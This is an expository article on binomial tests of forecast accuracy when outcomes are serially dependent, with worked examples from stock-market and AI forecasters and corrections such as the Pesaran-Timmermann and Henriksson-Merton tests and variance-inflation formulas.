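# Binomial tests of classifier accuracy when outcomes are serially dependent, and what they imply for judging AI forecasts

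## What a hit-rate test assumes and how successive outcomes come to be dependent

For trials with only two possible results, such as heads and tails, a binomial test compares the number of successes in a sample with the number expected under a stated probability of success. People who evaluate classifiers and forecasters use it to decide whether a record of correct calls is too good to be explained by luck. A correct call is a hit and scores 1, a wrong call is a miss and scores 0, and the hit rate is the share of hits among $n$ calls.

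The binomial test assumes that the outcome of each forecast is unconnected to the others. Forecasts often violate this assumption. One market rally can decide a month of daily calls, and one election can decide dozens of questions in a forecasting tournament. Statisticians call such outcomes dependent, and serially dependent when the connection runs from one outcome to the next in time. When outcomes are dependent, a given number of hits is usually weaker evidence of skill than the test indicates.

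### Counting hits against chance

*QuantHarness* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading system in which several language-model agents read price charts and choose between buying and selling. One case study uses a randomly chosen stretch of 100 bars of the S&P 500 index, where each bar records the opening, high, low and closing price over a fixed interval, such as four hours. The system made ten calls, five bars apart, and got eight right. This seems to be the source of the "up to 80% directional accuracy" in the paper's introduction.

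Judging that result requires a null hypothesis, which is a precise statement of what "just luck" means. The simplest is that each call has a 50% chance of being a hit, regardless of how the other nine turn out. Ten calls can then produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of hits and misses. One has ten hits, 10 have nine and 45 have eight, so 56 of the 1,024, or about 5.5%, have eight or more. That figure, slightly above the customary 5% threshold, is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

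For $n$ calls and a null hit probability $p_0$, the chance of $k$ or more hits is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{n-j}.$$

The sum has to start at $k$ itself, which is easy to get wrong. In *Using Stock Prices as Ground Truth in Sentiment Analysis*, Birbeck and Cliff (2018) trained a classifier on tweets about technology companies and traded on its output, making 253 correct trades out of 468. They first give the probability of exactly 253 hits, 0.789%, and rightly note that this is too specific an outcome to ask about. They then report 3.57% for 253 or more, but that is the probability of 254 or more. Including 253 raises it to about 4.4%. The error is harmless here but would matter in a sample of ten.

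With larger samples most people use the normal approximation:

$$z = \frac{\text{hit rate} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose a model forecasts, on each of 250 trading days, whether the market will be higher or lower 20 days later, and is right 145 times, a hit rate of 58%. Under a null of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/250}$, or 3.2 percentage points, so $z = 0.08/0.0316 = 2.53$. The chance of a $z$ at least that high is about 0.6% under the normal approximation and about 0.7% under the exact binomial distribution, so the model looks skilful by this test.

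The size of a test is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. A test is oversized if its size exceeds its stated level, such as 5%. Power is how often the test rejects a null that is false. With 250 calls and a null of 50%, a test at the 5% level rejects if there are at least 139 hits. A model with a true hit rate of 58% would reach that number about 80% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% about 45% of the time.

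All of these figures assume that the calls are independent. A single hit has variance $p_0(1-p_0)$, and the variance of a sum of hits is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. Independence makes every covariance zero, which leaves $n\,p_0(1-p_0)$ for the count and $p_0(1-p_0)/n$ for the hit rate. If hits tend to come with other hits, the covariances are positive and the true spread is wider than the formula gives. The hit rate of 58% is still the right estimate of the model's accuracy over the period, but luck alone could have moved it further from 50% than the formula implies.

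### Windows that share days

In the running example, the horizon ($H$), which is the time between a forecast and the outcome that settles it, is 20 days. The model makes a new forecast every day. Whether Monday's call is right depends on 20 daily returns, and whether Tuesday's is right depends on 19 of the same returns plus one new one, so the two calls have overlapping outcomes. The 250 calls together span 269 daily returns, enough for only thirteen 20-day windows that share no days.

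*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows that two averages of independent returns over $W$ periods, taken $h$ periods apart, have a correlation of $(W-h)/W$ if $h$ is less than $W$, and zero otherwise. For 36-month windows one month apart, the correlation is 35/36, or about 0.97, even though past returns don't help predict the next one. For 20-day windows one day apart, it is 19/20.

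The correlation of a series with itself $k$ periods earlier is its autocorrelation at lag $k$. Daily readings of a 20-day return have an autocorrelation of 0.95 at lag 1, 0.5 at lag 10 and zero from lag 20 on. The up-or-down labels are somewhat less autocorrelated than the returns, but still highly so. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) recounts the same problem in currency markets, where Hansen and Hodrick pointed out in 1980 that forecast errors become serially correlated when forecasts are made at intervals shorter than the period they cover.

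A made-up example shows the effect on hits. A price moves up or down by one point each day for 16 days. Every day, a model predicts a net rise over a five-day window.

```
Daily moves, days 1-16:          + - + + - + - - - + - + + + - +
Hits (1) and misses (0), in order of window:
                                 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
```

The daily moves change direction ten times in fifteen steps, but the hits and misses switch only twice in eleven, and their autocorrelation at lag 1 is about 0.6. Someone who saw only the second row might think the model had a good spell, a bad spell and a recovery, although it gave the same one-word forecast every time. The 16 days contain only three non-overlapping five-day windows (days 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15), and the model was right on two of them.

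The hits came in runs partly because the model made the same call every time. If a coin toss had decided each call, the hits would have depended on the coin as well as the market, and the runs would have broken up. Dependent outcomes produce dependent hits when the calls also persist, as they tend to when a model's inputs barely change from one day to the next.

Outcome windows overlap heavily when the forecast horizon is long. *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) forecasts returns on 14 US stocks over horizons of up to 365 trading days and reports a hit rate of 97.6% at the longest. The test set is the last 15% of a record that runs from January 2010 to about mid-2016, or roughly 245 trading days per stock. Any two 365-day windows that start within those 245 days share more than 100 days, so the test set does not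 contain two non-overlapping outcome windows for any stock. Mostafa and colleagues note that the number of effectively independent observations is far below the raw count.

### Overlapping inputs are a different matter

The ten windows that Xiong and colleagues describe as overlapping in their case study probably don't create the same problem, because they appear to be the stretches of price history that the system takes as input before each call. Elsewhere the paper gives the forecast horizon as the next three candlesticks. If the case study kept to that horizon, a call made at bar 50 covers bars 51 to 53 and the next call, at bar 55, covers bars 56 to 58, so the predicted stretches don't overlap even though the inputs overlap heavily.

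The distinction determines whether the 5.5% is valid. If returns are independent from bar to bar, then bars 51 to 53 carry no information about bars 56 to 58, and the ten outcomes are separate trials even though the system looked at nearly the same chart each time. With a horizon of 20 bars, neighbouring outcomes would share 15 bars and would not be independent. As an extreme example of dependence, suppose the ten calls came in five pairs, with both calls in a pair always right or wrong together. Then 8 of 10 correct would amount to 4 of 5, and the probability of getting at least 4 of 5 by chance is 6/32, or about 19%.

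The paper's main benchmark has overlapping outcomes. Xiong and colleagues compare each call with the next three closing prices, all measured from the same starting price, and count up to three hits per call. A sharp move in the first bar will often determine the result for all three closes. If bar returns are independent and normally distributed, the hits on any two of the three closes have a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.61. The benchmark has 100 calls per asset and therefore 300 scored closes, which a binomial test with $n = 300$ would treat as independent trials.

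Even in the case study, the outcomes may be partly dependent. All ten calls come from one short stretch of one index, and the correct ones include three buy signals in a row and later two more. If the market was trending during those bars, a system that repeated "buy" would have been right several times because of one lucky reading of the trend.

### States that last for months

A return state is a label for a market's return over some period, such as up or down, or bull or bear. Some states last much longer than any forecast horizon, partly because of the labelling rule. Kole and van Dijk (2013), in *How to Identify and Forecast Bull and Bear Markets?*, compare several ways of labelling the S&P 500 week by week. Under one rule, a rise of 20% from the last trough signals a bull market, and a fall of 15% from the last peak signals a bear market. Moves of that size usually take months, so the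 label rarely changes from one week to the next.

Such persistence can arise even when the market is unpredictable. Pagan and Sossounov (2003), in *A simple framework for analysing bull and bear markets*, applied a labelling rule of this general type to simulated prices. They found that a pure random walk, in which no price change helps to predict the next, accounts for bull and bear markets as well as more complex models do. Because the rule uses long stretches of prices, it turns unconnected returns into long runs of the same label.

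Forecasts of these states persist as well. Kole and van Dijk find that forecasts from rule-based methods depend mostly on the last known state, and that adding economic variables changes little. Under the 20%-and-15% rule, the forecasts signal a bear market late, sometimes after more than half of it has passed. This produces a long run of hits while a state lasts and a run of misses after it turns. A model that correctly labels every week of a two-year bull market has about 100 hits, but together they amount to one correct call. Spacing the forecasts so that their windows no longer overlap does not remove the dependence, because the same bull market still covers many of them.

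### One event behind many outcomes

Outcomes can be dependent even when they occur at the same time. Birbeck and Cliff's trades each lasted one hour and began on the hour, so trades in any one stock did not overlap. But the 468 trades were in four stocks (Apple, Tesla, Twitter and Facebook) during the same hours of January 2017, so news that moved technology shares in a given hour could determine the outcomes of up to four trades. The month had only 120 trading slots, and how much information the 348 trades beyond one per slot add depends on how closely the four stocks moved together.

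Forecasting questions are dependent in the same way, often more strongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. The winner of the 2024 presidential election affects the answers to many of those questions. A forecaster who assumes one winner will do very well or very badly on all of them together, so a high score may reflect one correct guess about the election. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, lists several markets on the same election as a possible source of correlation and recommends a different standard error for rounds that contain them.

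The $z$ of 2.53 in the running example thus depends on the choice of null hypothesis and on the variance assumed for the hit rate under that null. A 50% hit rate is only one possible null. In Mostafa and colleagues' data, 97.8% of the 365-day returns were positive, so even a hit rate of 97.6% is lower than always predicting "up" would have achieved. The standard error of 3.2 percentage points is correct only if the covariances between hits are zero.

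## Choosing the null hypothesis, and when the binomial test is exact

Dependent outcomes do not always spoil a binomial test. The test requires that the chance of a hit on the next call is always the same number, $p_0$, whatever happened on the earlier calls. Let $h_t$ be 1 if call $t$ is a hit and 0 if it is a miss. The probability of a whole record is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(h_1,\dots,h_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(h_t \mid h_1,\dots,h_{t-1}).$$

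If every factor is $p_0$ for a hit and $1-p_0$ for a miss, then each record with $k$ hits has probability $p_0^{\,k}(1-p_0)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such records, and adding their probabilities gives the binomial probability of $k$ hits exactly, even in a small sample.

This condition applies only to hits, so returns and forecasts can still depend on their own past in other ways. Suppose that, given everything known today, a price is as likely to rise tomorrow as to fall. Then a forecast of "up" or "down" has a 50% chance of being right every time, even if the forecaster repeats the same call for months or copies yesterday's move.

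Taamouti (2014), in *Finite-Sample Sign-Based Inference in Linear and Nonlinear Regression Models*, reviews the formal version, which Campbell and Dufour proved in 1995. They assume that each return is independent of the past, never exactly zero, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of hits for any rule that uses only past information then follows the binomial distribution with $p_0 = 0.5$. The returns need not be normal or equally volatile. Coudin and Dufour later showed that this result holds even if the size of a return depends on earlier returns, as when turbulent days cluster together, provided that a rise and a fall stay equally likely.

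Calls made by flipping a fair coin also meet the condition, no matter how persistent the market is. Sequential tests, which let an evaluator check a record while it is still growing, rely on the same step-by-step property.

The value of 50% matters because at any other value the chance of being right depends on which call the forecaster makes. If the chance of a rise is 60% every day, a call of "up" has a 60% chance of being right and a call of "down" has a 40% chance. A forecaster who makes both calls then has no single $p_0$, even though nothing about the market is predictable except that it tends to rise.

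### Where the argument fails

When horizons overlap, the forecaster makes the second call before anyone knows whether the first was right. If Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts each cover the next 20 days, each has a 50% chance of being a hit when it is made. But the product above uses the chance that Tuesday's call is right *given that Monday's was*, and the two windows share 19 days. If daily returns are independent and normal with mean zero, the total returns over the two windows have the same sign about 90% of the time. A forecaster who makes the same call on both days therefore has about a 90% chance of being right on Tuesday's call if Monday's is right, and about a 10% chance if Monday's is wrong.

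Taamouti describes a way to avoid this problem, due to Liu and Maynard. They compare the next day's return with the sum of the last 20 values of the predictor, instead of comparing one day's predictor with the next 20 daily returns. For a stationary predictor, the two comparisons have the same covariance. For up-or-down calls, this means counting each "up" as +1 and each "down" as −1, adding up the last 20 calls, and checking whether the sign of the total matches the next day's return. Each outcome is then a separate daily return, so the binomial test is exact again under the coin-toss null (leaving out days when the total is zero). However, this tests a different question, because the equality holds for covariances and not for hit rates, so a good record on 20-day calls could look mediocre on this test.

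A persistent state makes the binomial test wrong even without overlap. Suppose a market is in a bull or bear state each week, stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and spends half its time in each. Someone who always says "bull" will be right half the time in the long run, so the null of 50% is correct. But the test also assumes that calls are independent, and here the chance of a hit is 90% after a hit and 10% after a miss. Over 100 weeks this forecaster could easily score 65% or 35% without any skill.

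### Fifty per cent or the usual outcome

Haas (2023), in *The Cowles–Jones test with unspecified upward market probability*, argues that stock markets should rise more often than they fall because investors need compensation for risk. Cowles and Jones, who in 1937 devised one of the earliest tests of stock market predictability, had argued that an unpredictable market rises half the time. The departure from half is small over single days. In each of nine subperiods between 1928 and 2022, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose on 49% to 55% of days. The departure is larger over months. For example, an index of emerging-market shares rose in 60% of months from 1988 to 2022.

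At longer horizons, testing against a 50% null can make a useless model look excellent. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a version of Google's forecasting model TimesFM that had seemed to predict the direction of share prices with 77.8% accuracy, based on only about 45 windows. Cheung recreated the conditions on a much larger set of stocks and found an accuracy of 62.6% at a horizon of 128 trading days. Always predicting "up" would have scored 70.4% on the same windows. Mostafa and colleagues found that their model failed to beat the same rule both at 365 days and at shorter horizons.

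The always-up rule is a majority-class null, which compares the forecaster with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Comparing the two on the same windows is better than putting 70.4% into the binomial formula as if it were a known constant. Cheung uses McNemar's test, which drops the windows on which both were right or both were wrong and compares how many of the rest each got right. A model disagrees with the always-up rule only when it predicts "down", so it beats the rule only if more than half of its "down" predictions are right.

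This can leave very little evidence. At the 128-day horizon, the three S&P 500 test periods had only 5, 5 and 20 windows on which exactly one of the two was right. With five such windows, the two-sided p-value is 6.25% even if the same one was right every time. Cheung therefore does not claim significance at that horizon.

A forecaster can also have skill but a lower hit rate than someone who always predicts the majority class. Suppose the market rises in 80% of months, and a forecaster correctly calls 70% of the rises and 90% of the falls. The hit rate is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9$, or 74%, which is worse than always saying "up". But when this forecaster says "down", the market falls 43% of the time, compared with 20% overall, which is useful information for an investor.

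*On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II* (Henriksson and Merton, 1981) defines skill using two probabilities: $p_1$ is the chance of a correct call when the market does worse than a riskless investment, and $p_2$ is the chance when it does better. Forecasts have no value if $p_1+p_2=1$. Someone who always predicts that the market will do better has $p_1=0$ and $p_2=1$, and Henriksson and Merton compare this forecaster to a stopped clock. In a long bull market, this forecaster would pass a binomial test against 50%, even though $p_1+p_2$ is still 1. They consider the binomial test appropriate only if there is strong reason to believe that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal.

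Their own test holds fixed the number of times the market fell and the number of times the forecaster said "down". If the forecaster has no skill, the number of correct "down" calls follows the hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn.

### The hit rate that luck would give

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, offer a test of the same kind of null that works with the hit rate. Let $\bar y$ be the share of outcomes that are "up" and $\bar x$ the share of forecasts that are "up". If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, both are "up" with probability $\bar x\bar y$ and both are "down" with probability $(1-\bar x)(1-\bar y)$. The hit rate expected by luck is therefore

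$$P_*=\bar x\,\bar y+(1-\bar x)(1-\bar y).$$

The statistic compares this with the actual hit rate, $\hat P$:

$$PT=\frac{\hat P-P_*}{\sqrt{V(\hat P)-V(P_*)}}.$$

Here $V(\hat P)=P_*(1-P_*)/n$ is the usual binomial variance with the luck rate put in. $V(P_*)$ is the variance of the luck rate, which is itself an estimate:

$$V(P_*)\approx\frac{(2\bar y-1)^2\,\bar x(1-\bar x)+(2\bar x-1)^2\,\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n}.$$

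Uncertainty about a benchmark normally adds to the variance, but here it is subtracted because the hit rate and the luck rate come from the same sample and tend to move together. If a forecaster mostly says "up" and the sample happens to contain more rises than usual, both rates go up, so their difference varies less than the hit rate alone.

Suppose a model makes 250 forecasts with separate outcomes. The market rises 60% of the time, the model predicts a rise 80% of the time, and 60% of its forecasts are correct.

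| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model said "up" | 125 | 75 | 200 |
| Model said "down" | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Against a null of 50%, $z$ is $0.10/0.0316$, or 3.16, with a one-sided p-value below 0.1%. But the luck rate is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4$, or 56%, and the model's accuracy is only four percentage points higher. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is therefore about $0.04/0.0248$, or 1.61, with a one-sided p-value of about 5.4%. The model is also exactly as accurate as always saying "up", because half of its "down" calls were right.

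Replacing 50% with 56% in the binomial formula leaves out the subtraction and would give a $z$ of only 1.27. The Henriksson–Merton test on the same table compares 25 correct "down" calls with the 20 expected by chance and gives a p-value of about 7%. The normal approximation behind the 5.4% makes that figure slightly too low here.

*Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-category Variables* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) gives the formulas above and shows that the statistic is almost exactly $\sqrt n$ times the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The statistic is therefore close to the $t$-ratio from a regression of outcomes on forecasts, which can be computed with robust standard errors. The correlation is undefined if every forecast is the same. The luck rate then equals the hit rate, the variance is zero, and the statistic is $0/0$. The same happens if every outcome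 is the same, so a test period that contains only rises can't show whether a model can predict falls.

With three or more categories, such as bull, bear and flat, the null is weaker than full independence. If a model forecasts "bear" before every flat month and "flat" before every bear month, its forecasts are strongly related to outcomes, but the relation doesn't produce hits. A chi-squared test of independence could detect this relation, whereas the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic measures agreement between forecast and outcome.

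The statistic corrects the null hypothesis but doesn't solve the dependence problem, because its variance still assumes serially independent outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated forecasts that were unrelated to the outcomes, with an autocorrelation of 0.8 in the underlying series, and found that the test's rejection rate was often 20–30% at a nominal 5% level.

### States that usually stay the same

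When states persist, a forecaster can do well by repeating the last known state. If a state lasts from one day to the next with probability 0.9, this persistence forecast is right about 90% of the time. Suppose a classifier labels each coming day and is correct on 170 of 200 days, or 85%. Its accuracy is lower than that of the persistence forecast, but $z$ is 9.9 against a null hypothesis of 50%. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is also about 9.9 if both states and both predictions are equally common.

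In this example, the binomial distribution applies exactly to the persistence forecast, though not necessarily to the classifier. The persistence forecast is right whenever the state stays the same, which happens with probability 0.9 regardless of what came before. Over 200 days it should average 180 hits, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The classifier's 170 hits are about 2.4 standard deviations below that average.

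Comparing the classifier with the persistence forecast is fair only if yesterday's state is known today. If the last known state is $k$ days old, repeating it is right with probability $(1+0.8^k)/2$, which is 90% for a one-day delay, 82% for two days, 66% for five and 55% for ten. An 85% classifier would be impressive if labels took two weeks to arrive, and rules that date bull and bear markets by their peaks and troughs often take much longer. An evaluator who looks up yesterday's state in a finished chronology would give the persistence forecast information that nobody had at the time.

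A classifier can be less accurate than the persistence forecast and still be informative about turning points. Suppose the state changed on 20 of the 200 days, and the classifier predicted a change on 30 days and was right on 10 of them. It was also right on 160 of the days without a change, so its accuracy was 85%. Chance alone would make only three of its 30 warnings right, so ten is strong evidence of skill. Another classifier might predict ten changes and be wrong every time. It would also score 85%, with all 170 hits on days when nothing changed, but would show no skill. The Henriksson–Merton or Pesaran–Timmermann test can distinguish the two classifiers if it is applied to *changes* of state instead of the states themselves. Changes are independent of one another in this example, so this also removes most of the dependence problem.

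The Cowles–Jones test uses the ratio of sequences (pairs of consecutive returns with the same sign) to reversals. The share of sequences is the hit rate of the persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's sign will be the same as today's. If returns are independent and positive with probability $\pi$, that share should be $\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2$. Haas finds that it was 57% for the Dow between October 1958 and September 1968, when about 50% would be expected, and the test statistic was 8.0. From 2008 to 2022 it was 49%, with a statistic of −1.4.

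Haas corrects the variance to account for $\pi$ being an estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann subtract $V(P_*)$ for much the same reason. Haas's correction hardly matters when $\pi$ is near 50%, but it lowers the p-value from 6.6% to 3.5% in the first half of the emerging-markets data, where 64% of months were positive.

### A trading signal and the trend behind it

*Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (Taylor, 2026) is a recent example of how much the null can matter. According to the AMD model, which is popular among retail traders, the price settles into a range during Asian trading hours, makes a false break out of it during London hours, and then moves the other way in New York hours. A break below the range is therefore read as bullish and a break above it as bearish.

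Taylor tested this on Nasdaq-100 futures from January 2022 to July 2026. A bullish signal counts as correct if the 4 p.m. close in New York is above the midpoint of the Asian range, and a bearish signal if it is below. Taylor classed each of the 484 signal days as an uptrend if the daily close was more than 0.5% above a 20-day moving average, a downtrend if it was more than 0.5% below, and a ranging market otherwise. Taylor then compared the hit rate for each of the six combinations of signal and market type with 50%. Four of the six differed significantly from 50% after a correction for multiple tests.

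The last column below shows the hit rate expected from the regime alone. It is the share of all signal days in that regime, bullish and bearish together, on which the close was on the side the signal predicts.

| Regime | Signal | Days | Hit rate | Expected from regime |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uptrend | Bullish | 112 | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Uptrend | Bearish | 153 | 24.8% | 30.6% |
| Downtrend | Bullish | 71 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
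| Downtrend | Bearish | 72 | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Ranging | Bullish | 43 | 37.2% | 46.1% |
| Ranging | Bearish | 33 | 42.4% | 53.9% |

In downtrends, the regime explains the results almost perfectly. The market closed above the midpoint about 29% of the time after either signal, so the 70.8% hit rate for bearish signals is not evidence for the AMD model. Taylor similarly concludes that "the trend is doing the predicting".

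In uptrends, the signals did slightly worse than the regime alone would suggest. The market closed above the midpoint after 62% of bullish signals and 75% of bearish ones. If the days are independent, the two-sided p-value for this difference is about 2%. A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two signals within each regime and combines the results across all three, gives about 1.5%. So the signal may contain some information, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

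The starting price may be a simpler explanation. A bearish signal means that the price has just been above the top of the Asian range, so it may well still be above the midpoint when the signal appears. The signal fails if the price finishes above the midpoint, and from such a start even a random walk would do so more than half the time. 50% would then be the wrong null even without a trend. This can't fully explain the result, though, since the same effect should appear in downtrends and doesn't.

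The difference between the regimes' base rates also needs explaining, because a 69% chance of a high close in uptrends and 29% in downtrends is a very large gap for a market whose daily direction is hard to predict. Taylor does not state which day's close determines the regime. If it is the signal day's close, the label contains part of the outcome, because a strong afternoon makes the day more likely both to count as an uptrend and to end above the midpoint. Nobody could have known such a label when the signal appeared. Taylor acknowledges that the regime classification could be driving some of the result. Using the previous day's close for the label would remove this problem, and the signal's hit rate could then be compared with that of a simple trend-following rule.

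## Working out how far dependence inflates the variance

The variance inflation, $V$, is the true variance of the hit rate divided by the variance from the binomial formula, which assumes that hits are independent. If $V$ is 4, the true standard error is twice the binomial one.

### Adding up the covariances

A record of $n$ calls contains $n-1$ pairs of neighbouring calls, $n-2$ pairs that are two calls apart, and in general $n-k$ pairs that are $k$ apart. Suppose that every hit has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the correlation between two hits depends only on the distance between them. Each pair $k$ apart then has covariance $\sigma^2\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the autocorrelation of the hits at lag $k$. The variance of the number of hits is

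$$n\sigma^2+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,\sigma^2\rho_k .$$

The binomial formula has only the first term. Dividing the whole expression by $n\sigma^2$ gives

$$V=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k .$$

The same calculation applies outside forecasting. *Time series analysis of the response of measurement instruments* (2012) starts from the same sum over pairs to find the precision of an average of repeated readings. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), on fluid-flow simulations, divides the number of observations by this $V$ to get the effective sample size, $n/V$. With a $V$ of 5, 250 calls measure a hit rate only as precisely as 50 independent calls would.

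Because the autocorrelations add up, weak dependence that lasts can raise $V$ more than strong dependence that fades quickly. In a long record, a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring hits and none at longer lags gives a $V$ of 1.8, while a correlation of only 0.1 at each of the first 20 lags gives 5. Negative autocorrelations push $V$ below 1, and the binomial test then rejects too rarely.

The formula needs the true autocorrelations. Estimating them from the record at every lag up to $n-1$ can't work, because deviations from a sample mean always sum to zero. The terms cancel, and the estimated $V$ is zero whatever the data (or $1/n$, if the sample variance has $n-1$ in its denominator). *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* warns that such formulas need some truncation or smoothing in practice. In the cases below, theory supplies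 the autocorrelations, so they don't have to be estimated.

### How calls and outcomes combine

Hits can be independent even when outcomes are highly persistent, depending on the sequence of calls. Let $x_t$ be $+1$ if call $t$ is "up" and $-1$ if it is "down", and define $y_t$ the same way for the outcome. The product $x_ty_t$ is $+1$ for a hit and $-1$ for a miss, and it has the same autocorrelations as the 1s and 0s used so far.

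Let $a$ and $b$ be the means of the calls and the outcomes, and $g_x(k)$ and $g_y(k)$ their autocovariances at lag $k$. Suppose the forecaster has no skill, in the strong sense that the whole series of calls is independent of the whole series of outcomes. The average product is then $ab$, so the expected hit rate is $(1+ab)/2$. This is the luck rate of the Pesaran–Timmermann test in different notation. The covariance between two products $k$ apart is

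$$\begin{aligned}
&E[x_tx_{t+k}]\,E[y_ty_{t+k}]-a^2b^2\\
&\quad=(g_x(k)+a^2)(g_y(k)+b^2)-a^2b^2\\
&\quad=g_x(k)\,g_y(k)+a^2g_y(k)+b^2g_x(k).
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing by the variance of a single product, $1-a^2b^2$, gives $\rho_k$.

If the calls are balanced between "up" and "down" and change without pattern, then $a$ is zero and so is $g_x(k)$ at every lag. All three terms are then zero, so $V$ is 1 and the binomial variance is right, however long the market's states last. If the forecaster always makes the same call, $a^2$ is 1 and $g_x(k)$ is zero, which leaves only $g_y(k)$, so the hits are as serially dependent as the outcomes.

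Most forecasters are somewhere in between. Someone who says "up" on a random 80% of days has an $a$ of 0.6, so $a^2$ is 0.36. The autocovariance of their hits is therefore 36% of the outcomes' autocovariance, even though their calls have no pattern in time.

The term $b^2g_x(k)$ is easier to overlook. Suppose a market rises in 70% of periods, independently each time, and an unskilled forecaster calls "up" and "down" equally often, with an autocorrelation of $0.8^k$ at lag $k$. Each "up" call has a 70% chance of being right, and each "down" call has a 30% chance. Because the calls come in runs, the hits are serially correlated even though the outcomes are independent, and $V$ is about 2.3.

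When rises and falls are equally common, $b$ is zero and the rule becomes simpler:

$$\rho_k=g_y(k)\,E[x_tx_{t+k}].$$

The second factor is the share of pairs of calls $k$ periods apart that agree, minus the share that disagree. It can't exceed 1, so if the outcomes are positively autocorrelated, making the same call every time inflates the variance most. An evaluator with the list of calls can compute this factor by counting agreements at each distance, without modeling how the forecaster chose the calls.

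Serial dependence affects the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic less than the plain binomial test. The statistic depends on the covariance between calls and outcomes, which measures each series from its own sample mean, so in large samples only the product $g_x(k)g_y(k)$ remains in the variance. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a sum of such products for the variance of a correlation between two independent series. The special case in which both autocorrelations decline geometrically goes back to Bartlett in 1935. For the forecaster who says "up" on a random 80% of days, the outcomes' persistence inflates the variance in a binomial test but hardly affects the Pesaran–Timmermann test.

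The product rule assumes that a forecaster's calls are independent of the entire outcome series. Many forecasters violate this assumption because they react to past outcomes, even if their calls are useless for predicting what comes next. For example, the persistence forecast's calls are as persistent as the states it copies, so the rule implies that its hits are dependent, but in the two-state example of the previous section they are independent. For such forecasters, the evaluator has to estimate the autocorrelations from the hits themselves or simulate the forecasting rule.

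### Two-state markets

Take the earlier market that keeps its bull or bear state each week with probability 0.9. The autocorrelation of the states is 0.8 at lag 1, 0.64 at lag 2 and $0.8^k$ at lag $k$. Ignoring the small factor $1-k/n$, the sum is a geometric series:

$$V=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^k=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, $V$ is 9 for a forecaster who always says "bull". The standard error over 100 weeks is therefore about 15 percentage points rather than 5, which is why a forecaster with no skill could so easily score 65% or 35% in the earlier example.

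If the calls are balanced and as persistent as the states but unrelated to them, the hits have an autocorrelation of $0.8^k\times0.8^k=0.64^k$, and $V$ is $1.64/0.36$, or about 4.6. If the calls are balanced and uncorrelated over time, $V$ is 1. The same 100 weeks are thus equivalent to about 11, 22 or 100 independent trials, depending on the calls. Biermann (2019), in *Contingency Tests under Autocorrelation*, gives the general formula for $V$ with two states, $(1+\lambda\mu)/(1-\lambda\mu)$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series. Biermann credits it to a 1983 paper by Tavaré.

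The two states need not be equally common. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015) derives the variance of the share of time that such a chain spends in one state, in order to work out how long a sample must be. If the chance of switching is $\alpha$ from one state and $\beta$ from the other, dividing that variance by the binomial one gives

$$V=\frac{2-\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

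$V$ depends only on the sum of the two switching probabilities. Suppose bull markets last 100 weeks on average and bear markets 50. The weekly switching probabilities are then 1% and 2%, and $V$ is about 66 for a constant call. A record of 1,000 weeks, more than 19 years, is equivalent to about 15 independent trials. It would contain six or seven complete cycles on average, so each cycle contributes the equivalent of roughly two independent trials.

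### Overlapping 20-day returns

The formula in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* gives a correlation of $1-k/20$ between 20-day returns in the running example that start $k$ days apart. But the test scores only the direction of each return, so the relevant correlation is the one between their signs.

If daily returns are independent and normal with mean zero, a short geometric argument supplies it. Two such variables with correlation $\rho$ can be written as $u$ and $\rho u+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,w$, where $u$ and $w$ are independent with equal variance. Plot $u$ and $w$ as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the lines on which the two variables equal zero cross at an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The variables have opposite signs only in the two wedges between those lines, which happens with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The correlation of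 the signs is 1 minus twice that probability:

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho .$$

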